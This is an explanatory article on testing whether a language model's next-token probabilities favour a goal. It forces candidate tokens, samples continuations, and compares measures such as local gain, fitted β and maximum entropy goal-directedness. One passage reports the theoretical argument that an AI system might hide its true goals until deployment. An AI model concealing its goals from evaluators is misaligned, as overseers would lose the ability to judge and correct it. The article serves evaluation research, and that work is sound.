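# Testing whether a language model's token choices favour a goal by sampling continuations

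## How can sampled continuations show what a token choice leads to?

A language model generates text one piece, or token, at a time by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can find out what a particular choice leads to by inserting that token themselves, having the model finish the text many times, and counting how often the result meets some standard, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. If they do this for every plausible token at one position, they can check whether the model gives higher probability to the tokens that more often lead to text meeting the standard. This tests whether the model's choices favour a goal, in a sense of "favour" that involves only probabilities and outcomes.

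### Tokens, sampling and policies

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters, from a fixed vocabulary. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes most modern models as autoregressive, which means that each prediction depends on everything earlier in the sequence. The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities:

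P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

To produce text, software draws a token at random from the next-token distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Any claim about how often a model picks a token or succeeds afterwards therefore holds for a particular temperature.

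The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability distribution over actions. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) describes the usual way to apply these terms to a language model. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and all the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. Taking the action appends that token to the prefix with no added randomness, so all the uncertainty about how the text will end comes from the model's sampling of later tokens.

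Each token can be treated as a separate action, but Lambert mostly treats the entire completion as a single action, because training on human feedback usually scores a response as a whole. Both descriptions fit the same model, though the question of what a single token contributed makes sense only in the token-level description.

### A three-token example

Suppose a model is partway through a maths problem and the tokens A, B and C are all plausible next. The objective is a rule that scores the finished output, here 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A researcher forces token A, which means appending it whether or not the model would have drawn it, and then lets the model continue on its own. Each complete continuation is called a local rollout. The researcher samples many rollouts after A, and 70% end in a correct answer. The researcher then does the same for B and C.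 The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Token | Model's probability | Reference model's probability | Success rate after forcing (Q) | Advantage (Q − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The fourth column holds the candidate value, Q: the expected score when the researcher forces a given token and the model generates everything after it. In practice the researcher estimates Q by the average score over K rollouts, with an error that shrinks as K grows. The prefix value, V, is the expected score when the model picks the next token itself, and it equals the candidate values weighted by the model's own probabilities:

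V = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.60

A token's advantage is Q minus V, which is how much better that token does than the model's average choice at the same prefix.

Q depends on both the token and the model. A weaker model continuing from A might succeed 20% of the time, and sampling at another temperature might give a different rate. The definitions also don't tie a token's probability to its value. A model with the same three candidate values but the probabilities reversed, 0.1 for A and 0.6 for C, would have a prefix value of only 0.40. It would be just as able to finish the problem from A, but it would pick A less often.

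Weighted by the model's own probabilities, the advantages sum to zero whatever those probabilities are (in the example, 0.06 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0). Their average therefore cannot show that the model favours good tokens. Showing that requires an outside comparison, so the table has a column for a second model.

There is another way to read candidate values. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, a paper on training methods for reasoning models, start from the fact that under a pass-or-fail objective V is just the probability that a continuation succeeds. Adding a token is then a piece of evidence about success, and Bayes' rule applies:

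logit(Q) − logit(V) = log( P(token | success) / P(token | failure) )

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). In the example, token A opens 70% of the continuations that succeed (0.42 out of 0.60) and 45% of those that fail (0.18 out of 0.40). The ratio is about 1.56, and its logarithm, 0.44, is the distance between 0.60 and 0.70 on the log-odds scale. So a token with a positive advantage is one that turns up more often among successes than among failures. In principle a researcher could skip the forcing, let the model write freely, and sort the results by first token. But C would open only one continuation in ten, and rarer tokens would hardly appear. Forcing gives every candidate as many rollouts as the researcher cares to pay for.

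### Base models and training on a score

The second model in the table is a base model, the product of pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly web text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model from the Tülu 3 family, which had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

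Part of that further training can be reinforcement learning from a score. The model generates complete answers, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Scores that come from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one, are called verifiable rewards. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the update as pushing a token's probability up when its advantage (the table's last column) is positive and down when it is negative.

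In this test, the reference model is the model before the training being studied, often the base model. (In the training literature, "reference model" usually means a saved copy used to keep the new model from drifting too far.) In the example, the reference model splits most of its probability evenly between A and B. The trained model has moved probability from both B and C to A, the token with the best success rate. We would expect this pattern if training on correct answers had affected this choice, but one prefix is weak evidence.

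The gap of 40 percentage points between A and C keeps the arithmetic simple, but measured gaps between single tokens tend to be far smaller. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) forced each token that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, gave at least 1% probability, and sampled 128 continuations from each. They used 500 prefixes where the model was unusually uncertain, on problems it solved in two to six of eight attempts, which made consequential choices easier to find. The best and worst candidates at a prefix differed by 7.3 points on average, and at nine prefixes in ten the gap was no more than about 14 points. These figures are probably too high, because sampling noise tends to widen the gap between the best and worst estimates.

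Whole steps of reasoning can matter much more. In one response that Wang and colleagues examined, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, and in another a correct counting step raised it by 43. These are showcase examples, though. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how the success rate changed from step to step on a subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps made little or no difference.

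### Why look at single choices

The more familiar way to study a model's goals is to score its finished work. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully models use their capabilities towards a given goal. It infers those capabilities from subtasks, to separate a lack of capability from a failure to use it. Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities. Because this result is for whole tasks, it doesn't show whether the shortfall comes from a few decisions or from small lapses across thousands of tokens.

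The three-token example has the same problem. Scoring the finished answers from that prefix gives an overall success rate of 0.60. A model for which A, B and C each led to success 60% of the time would have the same overall rate, even though its choice of token at this position would make no difference to success. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by forcing each candidate token.

Failures are also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a study of an agent moving through a simple grid world, notes that an agent may fail because it has the wrong objective, misunderstands its situation, or cannot work out the right actions, and that these causes can look very similar from outside. Candidate values help separate some of them. If every plausible token leads to a low success rate, the model probably cannot do the task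 from that point. If one token leads to a high success rate but the model seldom picks it, inability to finish the task is a poor explanation, since the model usually finishes once that token is in place. The model may instead have misjudged the options or been pursuing a different objective, and candidate values for a single objective do not show which.

There are two reasons to want a measurement that does not depend on asking the model about its aims. First, the model's answer would also be sampled text, and nothing in the sampling process guarantees that it matches the choices the model makes elsewhere. Second, an interim research report, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, argues that a system whose objective extends across updates to its parameters could conceal its true goals until deployment. This argument is theoretical and is not evidence that current models do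 this.

### From backgammon to language models

People judged choices by playing on from them long before language models existed. In *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, Abramson and Korf (1987) proposed valuing a game position by its expected outcome if both sides played at random from then on. In games too large to search fully, they estimated that value by sampling final positions, and the estimates were good enough to produce reasonable play.

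The closest ancestor of the token test used the player's own policy instead of random play. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1996 paper posted online much later, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) took a backgammon program and tried each candidate move in a position. After each move, they let the program play both sides to the end many times with different dice, then averaged the results. Backgammon players call this a rollout. It estimates the expected value of taking action *a* in state *x* and following the policy afterwards, which is Q. The method required only access to the policy's decisions, so it could be used without knowing how the policy worked.

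The aim was to play better. The improved program made whichever move had the highest average, and on a set of about 800 test positions this cut the average loss per move of one simple neural network from 0.040 points to 0.0124, and that of a player that moved at random from 0.330 to 0.131. The original programs cannot always have been choosing the moves with the best rollout values, because then switching to those moves would have changed nothing. A policy's immediate choices can evidently be much worse than the ones it would make using the results of its own continuations. Whether this is also true of a language model's next-token probabilities has to be measured.

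Rollouts were introduced into language model training to address the credit assignment problem, which is how to decide which parts of a long answer deserve credit when the whole answer gets a single score at the end. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict V at each prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked such a network against averages over 256 continuations and found that, for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Their alternative, VinePPO, replaces the network with sampling. It feeds a partial answer back into the model, samples several continuations (nine by default), and uses their average score as V. The name comes from the "vine" variant of an earlier algorithm, which required resetting the environment to an intermediate state. This is rarely possible in robotics or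 video games, but with text it only requires re-entering the prefix. On two sets of maths problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and passed PPO's best result in less computing time.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, cautions that feeding the text back in can differ from resuming the original computation, and that such averages are unbiased estimates only for the sampling procedure the researchers declare. The survey classifies VinePPO as a token-level method, although Kazemnejad and colleagues compute one advantage per reasoning step and give it to every token in the step.

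The test as a whole has no single named protocol, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. Existing methods for parts of the test differ in their purposes and conventions. VinePPO estimates values along the path the model actually took, while Yang and colleagues also estimate values for the tokens it passed over. VinePPO subtracts V as its baseline, whereas Yang and colleagues subtract the plain average over the plausible candidates, which is 0.50 in the three-token example. Token B therefore equals one baseline and falls ten points below the other.

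## Which number says that a choice favours a goal?

In the three-token example, the advantages added up to zero once weighted by the model's own probabilities. The proof that this holds for every model takes two lines, with p(a) standing for the model's probability of token a:

Σ p(a) × (Q(a) − V) = Σ p(a) × Q(a) − V × Σ p(a)
= V − V × 1 = 0

The first sum is the definition of V, and the probabilities add up to 1. After the model appends a token, the value of the new prefix is that token's Q. So the expected success rate after the next token equals the current success rate, and the same holds at every later token. A sequence with this property is a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, where a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training reasoning models,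 applies the result to a model's chance of passing a correctness check as it writes an answer.

Even a model that reliably solves problems shows no drift towards correct answers, because V already includes its skill. In the three-token example, V would be 0.70 before and after the choice if the model always picked A, and 0.30 before and after if it always picked C, the worst token.

Drift does appear if a researcher looks only at answers that turned out to be correct. In the example, 70% of the successful continuations open with A, 25% with B and 5% with C, so their average value after one token is 0.63, a rise of 0.03. The failed continuations average 0.555, a fall of 0.045. Successes are more common than failures, so the smaller rise cancels the larger fall. Success rates therefore climb along correct answers because of how the answers were selected, and they would climb for any model whose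 candidate tokens differ in value.

Squaring the advantages stops them from cancelling but loses their direction. *BRIAR* proves that the expected sum of the squared advantages over the rest of an answer is V(1 − V), which is 0.24 in the example. This one token accounts for 0.018 of that. If the model's probabilities for A and C were swapped and everything after the choice stayed the same, V would fall to 0.40, but neither figure would change.

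In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) met the same obstacle in training. They wanted to reward a model for each step that raised its chance of success, but rewarding it with its own advantages gives the same update as rewarding correct answers alone. So they measured progress by how often a different model, the prover, succeeded when continuing from the same steps. The prover's advantages need not average to zero under the first model's probabilities. But a prover doesn't help if it can succeed from any step or almost never succeeds, because either way it gives nearly every step an advantage of about zero.

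The token test avoids the identity in another way. It compares the model's choice of token with a different method of choosing, called the comparator. The continuations still come from the model, so Q still describes what the model would go on to do.

### Gains and shortfalls

Local gain is the average candidate value under the model's probabilities minus the average under the comparator's. The simplest comparator is uniform choice, which gives each of n candidates a probability of 1/n. In the example, the gain over uniform choice is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. In general,

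gain over uniform = Σ p(a) × Q(a) − (1/n) × Σ Q(a) = n × Cov(p, Q)

Here Cov is the covariance across the candidates, which is positive when tokens with above-average probability tend to have above-average value. The probabilities in the example differ from their mean of 1/3 by 0.267, −0.033 and −0.233, and the values differ from 0.50 by 0.20, 0 and −0.20. The products average 0.033, and three times that is 0.10. (If the candidate list leaves out some tokens, the formula needs probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.)

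The gain depends heavily on which tokens count as candidates. Suppose a fourth token, D, has a probability of 1% and a success rate of 0.10. Including it lowers the uniform average from 0.50 to 0.40 and barely changes V, so the gain nearly doubles to about 0.195, even though the model hasn't changed. If the whole vocabulary counted as candidates, most of the gain would come from avoiding tokens that make no sense in context, which any fluent model does.

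A reference model is a stricter comparison than uniform choice. The one in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average value of 0.54, so the local gain is 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06. The reference model is already 0.04 better than uniform choice, so training accounts for 0.06 of the total gain of 0.10. Both averages use the trained model's candidate values, so the local gain compares only the choice of token. The reference model might solve the problem only 35% of the time from this prefix because it also finishes answers less well, but the local gain excludes that difference.

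A choice can favour the objective even when its local gain over the reference model is zero, because the reference model may favour the objective just as strongly. A positive gain is also weaker evidence than it seems, because training can produce one just by making the model more decisive. Suppose training only squared the reference model's probabilities and rescaled them. A and B would each have a probability of 0.444 and C 0.111, and the local gain would be 0.027, even though the change amplified an existing preference and did not involve the objective. Comparing the trained model with a sharpened copy of the reference model is therefore a useful check.

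A researcher can also measure how far the model is below the best candidate, rather than how far it is above a comparator. In the example, this shortfall is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Choosing A every time would gain 0.20 over uniform choice, so the model obtains half of the available gain. A small shortfall is informative only when the candidates differ. If all the candidates are within two points of each other, even a model that chooses at random will be within two points of the best.

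The candidate-token study by Yang and colleagues uses a related measure, Regret@1, which is the shortfall of the candidate that a given scoring method ranks first. If the score is the model's own probability, the top candidate in the example is A and Regret@1 is zero. When sampled, the model still has a shortfall of 0.10, because it picks B or C four times in ten.

The best candidate is the best option for this model, which might be far from the best possible move. In a small grid world, a search algorithm can find the optimal moves, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* counts how many of an agent's moves are optimal. That study estimated the agent's action probabilities from how often it made each move, because the probability of the action token approached 1 once the agent had written out its reasoning. When a token has only one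 plausible candidate, the local gain and the shortfall are both zero, whatever the model favoured while it was reasoning.

### Rank agreement and the fitted β

Gains depend on how much the candidates differ. Another approach is to check whether the more probable tokens are also the more valuable ones. For a single prefix, the simplest version is the share of candidate pairs that have the same order by probability as by value. In the example, A is above B and B is above C on both, so all three pairs agree.

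The candidate-token study extends this to many prefixes with a pairwise AUC, which measures how well the difference in score between two tokens at the same prefix predicts which has the higher value. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and random scores give 0.5. The researchers drop pairs whose estimated success rates differ by less than 8 percentage points, because sampling noise could easily reverse their order. But the best and worst candidates at a prefix were only 7.3 points apart on average, so many prefixes must contribute no pairs, and the result mostly describes choices that affect success more than usual.

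Rank agreement also doesn't measure how much the model's choices favour the goal. A model that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 would put every pair in the right order, but its gain over uniform choice would be 0.006.

To measure the strength of the relation, a researcher can fit a rule in which probability rises exponentially with value:

p_β(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b)), summing over all candidates b

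The parameter β is the inverse temperature. When β is zero, the rule chooses uniformly, and as β grows, it puts nearly all its probability on the best candidate. Negative values favour the worst candidate. The best-fitting β maximises the average log-probability of the tokens the model picks. At that β, the rule's average candidate value equals the model's, which is 0.60 in the example. The fitted β there is about 4.2, and it gives probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, close to the model's real ones.

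The quality of the fit gives another measure, the predictive gain:

predictive gain = Σ p(a) × log p_β(a) − log(1/n)

In the example, this is −0.90 + 1.10 = 0.20 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. On geometric average, the fitted rule gives the model's chosen token about 22% more probability than uniform guessing does. A rule that matched the model's probabilities exactly would gain 0.201 nats, and the fitted rule gains 0.197, so the candidate values account for almost all the unevenness in the model's choices.

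β depends on the units of the objective. If a correct answer scored 2 points instead of 1, every candidate value would double, β would halve to about 2.1, and the product β × Q would stay the same. The fitted probabilities and the predictive gain would not change. A β from one objective therefore cannot be compared directly with a β from another, while the predictive gain can.

But the predictive gain stays the same even when the candidates' success rates are closer together. The table below applies each measure to the original example and two variants. The first variant swaps the model's probabilities for A and C. The second keeps the original probabilities but changes the success rates to 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48.

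| Measure | Original example | A and C swapped | Success rates of 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gain over uniform choice | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Local gain over the reference model | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.006 |
| Shortfall from the best candidate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Fitted β | 4.2 | −4.2 | 42 |
| Predictive gain (nats) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

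The predictive gain is 0.20 in every column. It measures how closely probability follows value, whether probability rises or falls as value increases, so it has to be read together with the sign of β. It also has to be read with the local gain, because even when probability follows value perfectly, the choice might change the success rate by only one percentage point.

The problem with the predictive gain is even worse with only two candidates, because some β will reproduce any pair of probabilities exactly as long as the two values differ. The gain then measures only how uneven the probabilities are. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the gain is 0.19 whether their success rates are 0.90 and 0.10 or 0.51 and 0.50. Fitting a single β to many prefixes avoids much of this problem, since the same β has to work for both large and small differences in value.

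The fit can also start from the reference model instead of uniform choice, by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(β × Q) and rescaling. In theory, some kinds of training on a reward produce probabilities of this form. In the example, β is then 3.0, and the fitted rule predicts the trained model's choices 0.09 nats better than the reference model does.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

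For a single decision, the exponential fit is a special case of maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure defined in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). MEG is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

To calculate MEG, a researcher first describes the situation as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and marks some of the variables as decisions. A utility function, which plays the same part as the objective in the token test, scores the results. Next, for every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, the researcher takes the most random policy that reaches it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This produces a family of model agents, from hopeless to perfect, that all pursue the same goal and otherwise behave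 as randomly as possible. MEG is the predictive gain of whichever member best predicts the system's real decisions:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's real policy, π* ranges over the family of model agents, the sum runs over the decisions D, and |D| is the number of options at each decision. The family includes incompetent agents because otherwise a system that pursued a goal badly would count as not pursuing it.

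The simplest example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model agent has β = log 2 and gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

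When there are several decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on the actions that follow it. MacDermott and colleagues handle this with an existing algorithm called soft value iteration. It starts at the last decision, where the value of an action is just its expected utility, and works backwards. At each earlier decision it calculates

Q_soft(action) = E[ utility now + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_soft(next action)) ]

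and the model agent then picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β × Q_soft). For positive β, the logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum, equal to the average value of the next action plus a bonus for randomness. At the three-token prefix with β = 4.2, the softened value would be about 0.82. That is higher than the success rate of even the best token, because 0.60 comes from the average candidate value and about 0.22 from the bonus.

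The researchers prove that in a Markov decision process (a standard model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action) there is exactly one such policy for each attainable utility. To find the best β, their algorithm compares the real policy's expected utility with the model agent's, then raises β if the real policy does better and lowers it if it does worse. Predictive accuracy has a single peak in β, so these adjustments move β towards the best fit.

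The same approach works when the goal is unknown. The researcher chooses a class of utility functions, and the algorithm searches for the function and the β that together predict the policy best. If the utility function is a neural network, the search can stop before it finds the best fit, so the result is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues prove four properties of the measure:

- Multiplying the utility by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged.
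- MEG is zero for a uniformly random policy. Its maximum is the sum of log|D| over the decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one.
- If the decisions cannot affect the utility, MEG is zero.
- If a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate variables, MEG is at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the outcome, when all utility functions over each are allowed.

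Because multiplying by −1 doesn't change the score, a policy that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always gets it. The researchers point out that the two can be distinguished by making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random. The last property means that an agent pursuing a goal for next week through its effect on tomorrow's state will look at least as directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's goal. Similarly, if a language model's choice favours a correct final answer only through a correct intermediate result, the choice would look at least as directed towards the intermediate result.

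MacDermott and colleagues ran small experiments in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They tested policies that acted at random with probability ε and otherwise took the optimal action. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and by 0.9 it was close to zero. With a learned utility function, MEG fell from 26.1 to 0.09 over the full range of ε.

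One likely reason for the difference between 2.4 and 26.1 for the same policy is that the model agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a policy that acts at random one time in ten makes mistakes regardless of how serious they are. The exponential fit at a single token also assumes that worse mistakes are rarer, so it could give a low score to a model that strongly favours the best token but spreads its errors evenly.

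A second experiment made the task easier by widening the goal area from one square to four. As the area grew, MEG for the true reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9. It fell overall because more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. With a learned utility function, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if it had a narrower goal. For the one-square goal, the learned function scored 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. If the network can represent the true reward, a complete search should score at least as high, so the search probably missed the best fit.

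### How the one-position version differs

MEG calculates an action's value as if the fitted model agent made all the later decisions, whereas in the token test the real model makes them. Suppose token C starts a proof that a perfect solver would always finish but this model finishes only 30% of the time. A highly competent model agent might well choose C, since it would also complete the proof. The token test gives C a value of 0.30 and ranks A higher. It measures whether a choice is good given the model's own later behaviour, including its mistakes, while MEG measures whether the whole policy resembles that of an agent pursuing the goal.

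This means the token test needs much less computation. Soft value iteration has to work backwards from the possible endings, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG may be intractable in large settings. The token test needs only a batch of continuations for each candidate token. It also compares the model with uniform choice among a few plausible tokens, whereas MEG would use the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, MEG could reach 11.5 nats per token of text, much of it because the model avoids nonsense, while the token test with three candidates can reach at most 1.1 nats.

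To reduce the computation required, Xu and Rivera (2024) drop the named goal in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They compare the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it with the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. In practice, they train a classifier to distinguish policies produced in these two ways. A high ratio of the first probability to the second suggests that the policy is optimised for some goal, but doesn't identify the goal. Their language model experiment is even less relevant to single choices, since it used a classifier on the model's internal activations to distinguish versions trained on one token per text from versions trained on every token. A researcher couldn't use either result to determine whether choosing A favours a correct answer.

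### Technical objections to MEG

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that MEG gives strange results in some cases and cannot be computed in others. They also make a broader, separate claim that goal-directedness is not an objective property.

In one of their cases, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone, which cannot move. MEG is zero in both cases because it is always zero when decisions cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in these cases, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed.

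In the token test, if A, B and C all led to success 60% of the time, the local gain would be zero for every set of probabilities, so it would not show whether the model favours correct answers. A zero is much more informative at a prefix where the candidates' values differ widely. Researchers can tell the two situations apart by reporting the spread of candidate values with the gain.

Sampling noise makes this problem with the predictive gain worse. Two tokens with the same true success rate will usually have slightly different estimated rates, such as 0.51 and 0.50. As the two-candidate example showed, that difference is enough to give an estimated predictive gain of 0.19 if the model's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, even though the true gain is zero. The estimated local gain would be only 0.003, so the noise distorts it much less.

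The third case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how the model is set up, because different moves could lead to different states with the same utility. This is a difficulty when the goal is unknown, since the states might differ in value under some utility function. Once the utility function is fixed and every policy gets the same utility, the most random policy is uniform and MEG is zero. The token test avoids this ambiguity because it always starts from a fixed rule for scoring finished text.

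Local gain does not settle how specific the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. Similarly, token A might lead more often both to correct answers and to correct answers of under 500 words, so a positive local gain for one objective does not rule out the other. Researchers can compare the two objectives without sampling again, by scoring the same saved continuations under both rules. If the rules rank the candidate tokens differently, the model's probabilities provide some evidence about which rule they follow more closely.

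When two mice choose at the same moment while each watches the other, each decision depends on the other, so the network contains a loop and the usual calculation doesn't work. Methods from game theory can sometimes solve such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The token test avoids this problem because it doesn't require calculating what an ideal agent would do. If the continuation includes replies from another model, the researcher can run that model too and average over the results. Q then holds only for that partner, and a human partner would be much harder to simulate.

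MacDermott and colleagues point out that, with a flexible enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions. They give the example of measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs, which they say would not be very insightful. The token test has the same problem. A researcher could invent an objective that scored any text by the log-probability of its next token. Tokens the model favoured would then have higher values by definition, and the fit would be perfect with β = 1. To avoid this circularity, researchers need to choose the objective before looking at the probabilities, and it should depend on how the text turns out rather than on the token they forced.

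## How is the test carried out at one position?

Besides choosing an objective, a researcher has to decide such things as where to test and which tokens to include, and these decisions can change the result. The procedure below combines steps from several studies, none of which carried out all of them.

1. Write down the objective, the comparator and the measure, such as local gain over the reference model. Fix the temperature and the length limit as well.
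2. Have the model answer a prompt, then choose positions in the answer by a rule that doesn't depend on any later sampling. The prefix is the prompt plus everything before the chosen position.
3. Record the probability of each possible next token, and list every token above a chosen threshold as a candidate.
4. Append one candidate to the prefix.
5. Have the same model write K separate continuations from there.
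6. Score each continuation. The average score estimates that candidate's Q. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every candidate.
7. Calculate the measure from the estimated values and the token probabilities, and report it with the spread of the values.
8. Simulate the experiment many times with one shared success rate for all the candidates, and count how often noise alone gives a result as large as the real one.

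### Forking Paths Analysis

Steps 2 to 6 closely follow Forking Paths Analysis, a method that Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They wanted to know whether changing a single token could change a model's final answer.

The method starts with a base answer, in which the model takes its most probable token at every position (greedy decoding). At each position, the researchers listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They forced each one and sampled 30 continuations, and a second language model extracted the final answer from each continuation. This gave them a distribution of final answers for every candidate token. They then averaged these distributions, weighted by the token probabilities, to get one distribution for the position as a whole:

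o(t) = Σ p(w) × o(t, w), summing over the candidate tokens w at position t

If we keep only the share of correct answers, o(t, w) becomes the candidate value Q and o(t) becomes the prefix value V.

The token test should use a plain average of the sampled continuations, although Bigelow and colleagues weighted each one by its probability. Sampling already produces probable continuations more often, so weighting them counts the probability twice. One long continuation can easily be thousands of times more probable than another, and then a few of the 30 would have nearly all the weight.

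To find abrupt changes, the researchers measured how far the distribution at each position was from the distribution at the start, which gave a single series of numbers for each answer. A statistical model then divided the series into segments, fitted a straight line to each, and estimated the number of breaks. The researchers counted an answer as having a break when the odds of at least one were above nine to one.

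They also estimated how likely the model was to get through the whole answer without sampling a token that would have greatly changed the outcome. At each position, they added up the probabilities of the alternatives whose answer distribution was more than 0.6 away from that of the base token. With two possible answers, 0.6 corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points. If h is this total, the survival rate is the product of (1 − h) over all positions. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies the values of h themselves, which would make survival rise along the answer, so it is probably a misprint.)

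The model was a version of GPT-3.5, and the researchers tested it on 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
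| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (short stories with two possible endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA example, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome at each of the first 33 tokens. The model then wrote "Mia" when naming an actress with a certain date of birth, and almost all the continuations from there ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In LastLetter, many of the breaks came at the end, where the model spelled out its answer. These breaks are less interesting because a token that states the answer will obviously affect it.

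The survival rates need more caution than the examples. In CoinFlip, the distributions stayed mostly flat, but the average survival rate was only 0.20. If the base answer had avoided an 80% risk of a large shift, the distribution should have moved towards the base answer as those risks passed. The double weighting could be one reason for the mismatch, because it can make a single unusual continuation look like a large shift.

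Forking Paths Analysis measures how much a token changes the outcome, not whether the model prefers the better token. In a physics question from MMLU, the model had a 54% chance of writing 9 as the first digit of its result and a 29% chance of writing 8. The correct answer began with 8, and writing 9 led to a wrong answer. If the model had given 8 the higher probability, the distance between the two outcomes would have been the same, but the local gain would have had the opposite sign.

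A fork may change the final answer without changing the chance of success. In a GSM8k question, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by". The correct answer was 21, so both were wrong, and the two tokens could have equal values under an objective that only rewards correct answers.

### Choosing positions

The simplest rule is to pick positions at random from the model's answers. The average result then describes the answers as a whole, but most of the positions contain no real choice. Ko, Lee and colleagues searched for single tokens that sharply lower a model's chance of solving a maths problem in *Cliff Tokens* (2026). In answers from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, 64% to 78% of the tokens had a probability above 99%. With a threshold of 1%, each of those positions has only one candidate, so there is nothing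 to compare.

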